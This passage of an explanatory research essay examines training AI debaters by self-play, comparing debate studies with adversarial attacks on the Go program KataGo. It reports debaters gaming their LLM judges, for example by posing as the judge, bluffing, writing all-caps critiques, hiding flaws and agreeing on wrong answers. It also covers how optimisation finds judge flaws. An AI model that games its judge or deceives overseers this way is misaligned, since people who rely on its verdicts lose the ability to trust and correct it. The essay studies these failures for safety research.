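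On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. When a critique was added, accuracy rose. But choosing the most damaging critique was hardly better than choosing one at random. The main experiments used only 28 questions from three sets, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

In the DeepMind team's preliminary runs, by contrast, debate with a critic that didn't train alongside Alice did no better than ordinary RLAIF, and sometimes did worse. The same was true of debates that could end in a draw. The difference may arise because choosing among 20 solutions can only find things the model already writes fairly often, and an untrained critic can deal with those. Longer training can produce behaviour that the model almost never showed at the start, such as posing as the judge. Arcadia Alignment says its method can't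 capture exploits that work across many questions.

Training both players doesn't always produce a useful game either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to play prover–estimator debate about QuALITY stories. Larger models decided the final checks, and their answers were treated as the truth. Guan and Hou trained Bob, the estimator, to give accurate probabilities and rewarded Alice, the prover, for raising claims he got wrong. The players ended up exploiting weaknesses in Bob's estimates or making uninformative moves instead of arguing truthfully.

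Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty between ideal players may not make real players honest. The conclusion may well be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. Alice received at most 20 updates, and before training the model sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so it may have been too weak to play the game.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) studies debate as a mathematical model of learning. In that model, even slight noise in the judge's feedback can reduce the learner's accuracy disproportionately, and debaters who cooperate can teach better than debaters who compete. Averaging eight verdicts, as the DeepMind team did, removes some random noise but not the judge's systematic errors.

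### A narrow gap between debater and judge

The table compares the three main training studies. Arnesen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the verdicts, whereas the two mathematics studies mainly measured the accuracy of the solutions, which can improve while the verdicts get worse.

| Study | Accuracy during training | Effect of the opponent on exploits | Debater compared with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
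| Arnesen and colleagues | Verdicts improve by 4 points | Replies add little, but debaters rely on evidence more than consultants do | A smaller model, but able to read the story |
| Wells and colleagues | Solutions improve | The critic finds exploits of its own | A stronger model with shortened reasoning |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Solutions improve, then stay level | Alice's exploits mostly disappear, while Bob keeps some | Slightly worse at first, better after a little training |

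None of these debaters was much more capable than its judge. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems by itself, so it could in principle check most answers by working them out. Alice's best result with debate was 74.7%. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which both their debater and their judge could handle well. The DeepMind researchers think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the debater's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot solve alone, and the runs with the weakened judge, in which Bob bluffed most, come closest to testing that.

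### Longer training, human judges and open questions

Nobody knows whether accuracy would stay level for much longer than it did in the DeepMind runs. The researchers report progress as a percentage of training rather than a number of steps. They had later versions of each player debate earlier ones, and found that both players seemed to stop improving after about 40% of training. Accuracy stayed level after that, which is encouraging, but a larger model, or one trained at a higher learning rate, might find exploits that these players missed. The blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* hypothesises that strong enough optimisation will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something is added to prevent it.

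All the judges in these studies were language models. Arnesen and colleagues came closest to using people because they trained their judge on human verdicts, but no person judged the debates that trained their model. People might dismiss an all-caps critique that fools Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but a debater trained against human judges might find subtler ways to fool them.

All the questions also had known answers. In mathematics, the judge can expose a false objection by repeating the calculation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. For such questions, the researchers suggest measuring progress with a stronger model that takes no part in the training, which would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge. But if both models were too easily impressed by Eve's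 references, accuracy would seem to improve as the debaters learned to exploit that.

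## Which lessons of self-play in games carry over to debate?

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Noam Brown*, Brown, an OpenAI researcher who co-created the first programs to beat top human players at no-limit poker, explains that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. (If one role has an advantage, the players have to take turns in it.) In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to choose at random. Debate is also a two-player zero-sum game if one debater's win is the other's loss and the judge never changes, even if the judge always picks the debater who used more commas. With that judge, the strategy is to write as many commas as the length limit allows.

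The target of self-play under any fixed judge is optimal play for that judge. This is enough in Go, but in debate optimal play also has to lead to the truth, and nothing about self-play ensures that it does. Most of the practical lessons from game-playing programs still apply, but only to training debaters to win the judge's verdict.

### Equal opponents

Self-play gives each player an opponent of suitable difficulty. Irving and colleagues point out that if both players start with random moves, either can win by becoming slightly better than random, and each improvement then makes the other player's task harder. In Go, this process teaches players to control more of the board, while in debate it teaches them to persuade the judge. What debaters learn at each stage therefore depends on which arguments the judge rewards.

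Playing against a copy also keeps the players equally strong. A mismatch in Go mostly wastes training time, but in debate it could be dangerous, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that the opponent can't refute. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same network for both players.

But one network can be better at one role than at the other. In the Google DeepMind experiment, one network played both roles, yet the critic dominated until the researchers limited its word count. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says that learning one role may interfere with learning the other, but that separate networks would need twice the memory.

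Go players see the same board but not each other's thoughts. For debate, Irving and colleagues suggest showing each debater the other's *activations*, the numbers its network computed on earlier turns. They expect this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. It would probably help less against obfuscated arguments, because the debater making one doesn't know where the error is either.

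### Compensation for speaking order

In Go, the player who moves second gets extra points so that equally strong players win about equally often. Equal win rates would be the wrong aim in a debate where Alice gives an answer and Bob criticises it. If Alice is right 75% of the time and a bonus for Bob makes each of them win half the debates, at least a third of Alice's correct answers will lose. A bonus makes more sense if both debaters state an answer and the correct one is equally likely to come first or second.

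Developers also need a score to add the bonus to. Irving and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts can replace a finer score if they vary enough, and the DeepMind team averaged eight verdicts per debate. But adding a constant to all of Alice's rewards wouldn't change which answers earn her the most. Extra points matter in Go because they change who wins close games. The equivalent in debate would let the disadvantaged speaker win with four of the eight votes instead of five.

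### Playing from behind

A Go player who is losing may start a large fight. Suppose White can either play safely and lose by 2 points, or start a fight with a 20% chance of winning by 10 and an 80% chance of losing by 30. The fight worsens White's expected result from −2 to −22 points, but White should still start it, because only winning counts.

Debaters who expect to lose have the same reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues think this could be useful if the gamble is a search for a subtle argument that might prove important, but bad if it is a lie. They suggest letting the judge give Alice any score a between −1 and 1, and Bob −a, so that gambles that usually weaken a debater's position lower its expected score. The judge would then have to decide how much better one side was, which is harder than naming a winner.

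If the reward is the average of eight verdicts, a bluff with one chance in four of winning all eight votes earns 0.25 on average, the same as with a single verdict. Averaging also rewards debaters for raising small doubts. In the DeepMind experiment, Bob learned to complain about ambiguous wording, such as whether numbers had to be real or could be complex. This sometimes won him part of the reward but rarely a majority of the votes, so a majority rule would have given him little reason to do it.

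### Which move was the mistake?

An amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but may not know which moves were mistakes. AlphaZero handles this credit assignment problem by playing many games and searching before every move. According to a description of the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, AlphaGo's search suggests a better move at every turn, whereas a language model trained with simple reinforcement learning only learns whether its answer was right and has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens mattered.

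A single verdict at the end of a debate doesn't show which of a debater's speeches were good. In DeepMind's three-turn debates, Alice's solution and her later rebuttal received the same reward, so if the solution was wrong but an indignant rebuttal won the judge over, training reinforced both. Arnesen and colleagues get more precise feedback by playing out the debate from two alternative speeches, but the judge still supplies the scores.

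Irving and colleagues consider giving each step of the debate its own pair of players and having the judge name a winner for every pair. A player would then have no reason to defend a lie told earlier by another player on the same side. But this gives up the main advantage of judging a finished game, because the judge would have to assess statements from the middle of a debate, which is like asking an amateur to grade individual Go moves.

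### KataGo's blind spot

Researchers had good reasons to expect self-play to remove a player's weaknesses. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to optimal play, and a player with an obvious weakness should lose to a copy that finds it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat it. The attacker could query KataGo's network to find out how it would play in any position, but couldn't see the network's parameters.

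One attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attacker secured a corner of the board and left a few stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Human players would normally have removed the stray stones as dead, but KataGo had trained and was playing under Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board as it stands. KataGo got no points for the empty area around the stray stones because it connected to stones of both colours.

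This attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The games were scored correctly under the rules KataGo had trained on. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the patched version of KataGo found a more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

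The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% back to 92%. They also found an unrelated "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones.

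Tseng and colleagues then tried two defences of their own. They put KataGo and an attacker through nine rounds in which each learned to beat the other. They also trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from the type KataGo uses. The table shows how often attackers won using rings. Search is the number of simulated continuations the defending program explored before each move.

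| Defence | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Training on ring positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and the newly trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations. But none of the defended programs was as hard to fool as a person, who can learn to deal with the rings quite easily.

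Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program whose only opponent has the same strength and evaluates positions the same way may never explore the positions it misjudges. They haven't proved this, and acknowledge that deep learning more generally could be responsible.

If they are right, debaters trained against copies of themselves could share blind spots too. Suppose neither Alice nor Bob ever considers that several references might come from one source. Alice could then treat Eve's three references as independent in every debate, and Bob would never object. This can cause harm without an outside attacker, because ordinary questions will contain flaws that both players overlook. Even a perfect judge might not help if the judge only settles points the players dispute.

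Developers could train debaters against more varied opponents. Tseng and colleagues mention methods that build up a population of strategies, and DeepNash, a program that approximates optimal play in the board game Stratego, but they didn't test either as a defence for Go. Developers could also copy the attack by freezing a trained debater and training a new opponent to beat it. In Go, the new opponent's wins prove that the frozen player has a weakness, but in debate the opponent may have exploited the judge instead. Developers without an answer key would have to read the debates to tell which happened.

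### Thinking longer before answering

AlphaZero plays better with more search, and Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could similarly strengthen an answer by simulating debates about it first. KataGo's results show that search has limits even when the scoring is perfect. Wang and colleagues' attacker still won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million continuations per move, and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search worked better when combined with training on ring positions. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), by the research organisation FAR.AI, an attacker beat the December 2023 version 65% of the time when KataGo searched 4,096 continuations and 27% at 65,536.

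Extra search can also make debate less reliable when the judge is fallible. Suppose one in 1,000 arguments a liar might produce exploits a mistake by the judge. A liar who tries one argument will almost never find such a mistake, but one who tries 800, the number of continuations AlphaZero explored per move in training, has a 55% chance of finding at least one. The honest player can search for replies, but a good reply only helps if the judge accepts it. Extra search is therefore safest where the judge's mistakes are rare compared with good refutations.

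### Going round in circles

In Wang and colleagues' results, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, which forms a circle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. In that game, a player who always trains to beat the latest opponent will switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without learning to choose at random. Some researchers had argued that real games like Go become less circular as players improve, which should have made such results unlikely at KataGo's level of skill.

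Irving and colleagues worry that debate training could cycle in a similar way. Both players would learn to be honest and to point out lies. With no lies left to point out, they would lose the ability to do so, and one of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

The table shows a simple version. A player who chooses "check" is honest and looks for lies, while a player who chooses "trust" is honest and spends the whole debate on their own case. Each number is the average score of the player in that row.

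| | Opponent checks | Opponent trusts | Opponent lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0 | −0.1 | +1 |
| Trust | +0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lie | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If both players check, each can gain 0.1 by trusting instead. If both trust, each can gain 1 by lying, and if both lie, each can gain 1 by checking. This cycle can make training unstable. Optimal play in this game is to check and trust equally often and to lie about 5% of the time, so even players who reach the equilibrium will sometimes lie. If checking carried no penalty, optimal players would never lie. Irving and colleagues similarly say that behaviour near equilibrium depends heavily on how much judges are instructed to value a better argument compared with having a flaw pointed out.

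One remedy is to keep older versions of the players as opponents, so that the current players don't lose the ability to beat them. The first AlphaGo trained against such a pool, but its successors did well without one. Irving and colleagues say a pool sometimes prevents cycles but isn't guaranteed to. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, KataGo could still beat all the earlier attackers, probably because its training data included games from every previous round, but it had trouble with the next attacker.

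The DeepMind team saw no clear sign that its players were going in circles when older and newer versions debated each other. The rules may have helped, because Bob earned points only when the judge ruled against Alice, so he always had a reason to look for flaws. If both debaters could give the same true answer and tie, as the 2018 proposal allows, they would get much less practice at refuting lies.

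### Do the players have to compete?

Most self-play successes come from games that are competitive by definition, but the designers of a debate can choose how to reward the players. Kovařík argues in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that changes that may seem sensible, such as penalising both debaters when a debate leaves the judge confused, would probably break debate as a way of checking an AI system's answers.

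In one of Kovařík's examples, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Suppose the debater has an even chance of winning without mentioning it. Mentioning it raises that chance to 55% if the judge can follow, but there is a 10% chance that the judge just gets confused. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the debater's expected score is:

- 0 for keeping quiet;
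- 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 for mentioning the flaw, if confusion counts as a draw;
- 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01 for mentioning the flaw, if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

A penalty meant to encourage clear arguments gives the debater a reason to hide a fatal flaw. Whenever the players' total reward can change, each has to weigh exposing the other against keeping that total high. In a zero-sum game they have no such shared interest, even if they remember earlier debates and could return favours.

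A commenter on the post pointed out that players with exactly opposed rewards can still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. In Kovařík's example, I think something is chocolate, and you hate me and think it is poison, so we are both happy for me to eat it. Kovařík expected this to be rare between copies of one model, which should hold the same beliefs. That is an advantage of training against a copy, although the copy will also have the same blind spots.

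Researchers have since had good results with cooperative designs. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) train one model to answer users and another to give it feedback. An answer scores 1 if a judge model considers it safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. Much of the feedback model's reward is the revised answer's score minus the original's, so it is penalised if the revision turns a good answer into a bad one. It also earns reward for recognising which answers the judge will consider bad.

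The original model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of a set of prompts designed to get around its safety training, compared with 4.6% for the trained pair. On a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, needless refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. These large improvements show that a second model can help without being an opponent. But both models get more reward when the judge approves, so neither would gain by exposing an unsafe answer that the judge considered safe.

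The collaborating experts in Jiang and colleagues' study have the same problem. When both settle on a wrong answer (an "agreement trap" in the study's terms), the judge nearly always accepts it. Jiang and colleagues prompted their models to cooperate but didn't train them on the judge's verdicts, so the models had no opportunity to learn to agree on wrong answers deliberately.

Kovařík's argument and these results are compatible. Cooperation works well if the models are already trying to be right, or if the judge rarely approves bad answers. Debate is meant for cases where developers can't count on either. In those cases, a player who is rewarded for exposing the other seems worth keeping, even though Bob learned to bluff.

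### Beyond two players

Another reason to keep debate competitive is that self-play loses its guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games. In the Latent Space interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Noam Brown says that self-play converges to optimal play in games like Go but runs into difficulties elsewhere. *Noam Brown's interview with Latent.space*, an analysis of the conversation, quotes his prediction that outside such games "you're going to end up with really weird behavior." According to notes on his Berkeley talk, *Lecture 06* (2025), people's intuitions about self-play are "overfit" to games like Go and chess.

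When two drivers meet on a narrow road, for example, both have to keep left or both have to keep right. Self-play may teach a program to keep left, which works with copies of itself but causes a crash in a country where people keep right. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any optimal strategy secures at least the value of the game against every opponent.

Brown worked on this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues chose the same game for *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* because its players have both shared and conflicting interests, whereas in purely adversarial games researchers can apply reinforcement learning in a simple and principled way. A Diplomacy program has to work with people, so it has to know how they play. Cicero, the program Brown's team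 built for the game, negotiated with human players in ordinary language and, according to Latent Space, ranked in the top 10% of them.

Debate counts as a two-player game only because the judge acts as a fixed rule. If developers retrain the judge to catch the debaters' latest tricks, they change the game, and strategies that were optimal may no longer be. They may need to retrain it anyway, but then they can't rely on self-play's guarantee for the whole course of training. If a third debater were added, two of the three could gain by working together. Irving and colleagues note that solving games with three or more players belongs to a harder class of problems, and that the most impressive results in machine learning have come from two-player zero-sum games.

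### Language games scored by rules

Self-play with language models can work when rules decide the winner. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) have language models play multi-turn zero-sum games against constantly improving versions of themselves. The models get the same kind of automatic curriculum as AlphaZero, and nobody has to write problems or supply answers. According to the overview of *SPIRAL*, the reasoning they learn also makes them better at mathematics and general reasoning tests.

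*SPIRAL* is evidence that language models can learn from self-play and that some of what they learn is useful outside the game. The rules of each game determine the result, so the paper isn't evidence about judges. The researchers could measure whether the skills carried over to mathematics because mathematics tests have answer keys.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, use a game called Adversarial Taboo, which is played through ordinary conversation. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising, while the defender tries to work out what it is. A program can check whether the defender has said the word, however subtle the conversation. The models reportedly get better at reasoning, but the attacker wins by misleading the defender. Scoring the game correctly therefore doesn't make the players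 honest unless the rules also make honesty the way to win.
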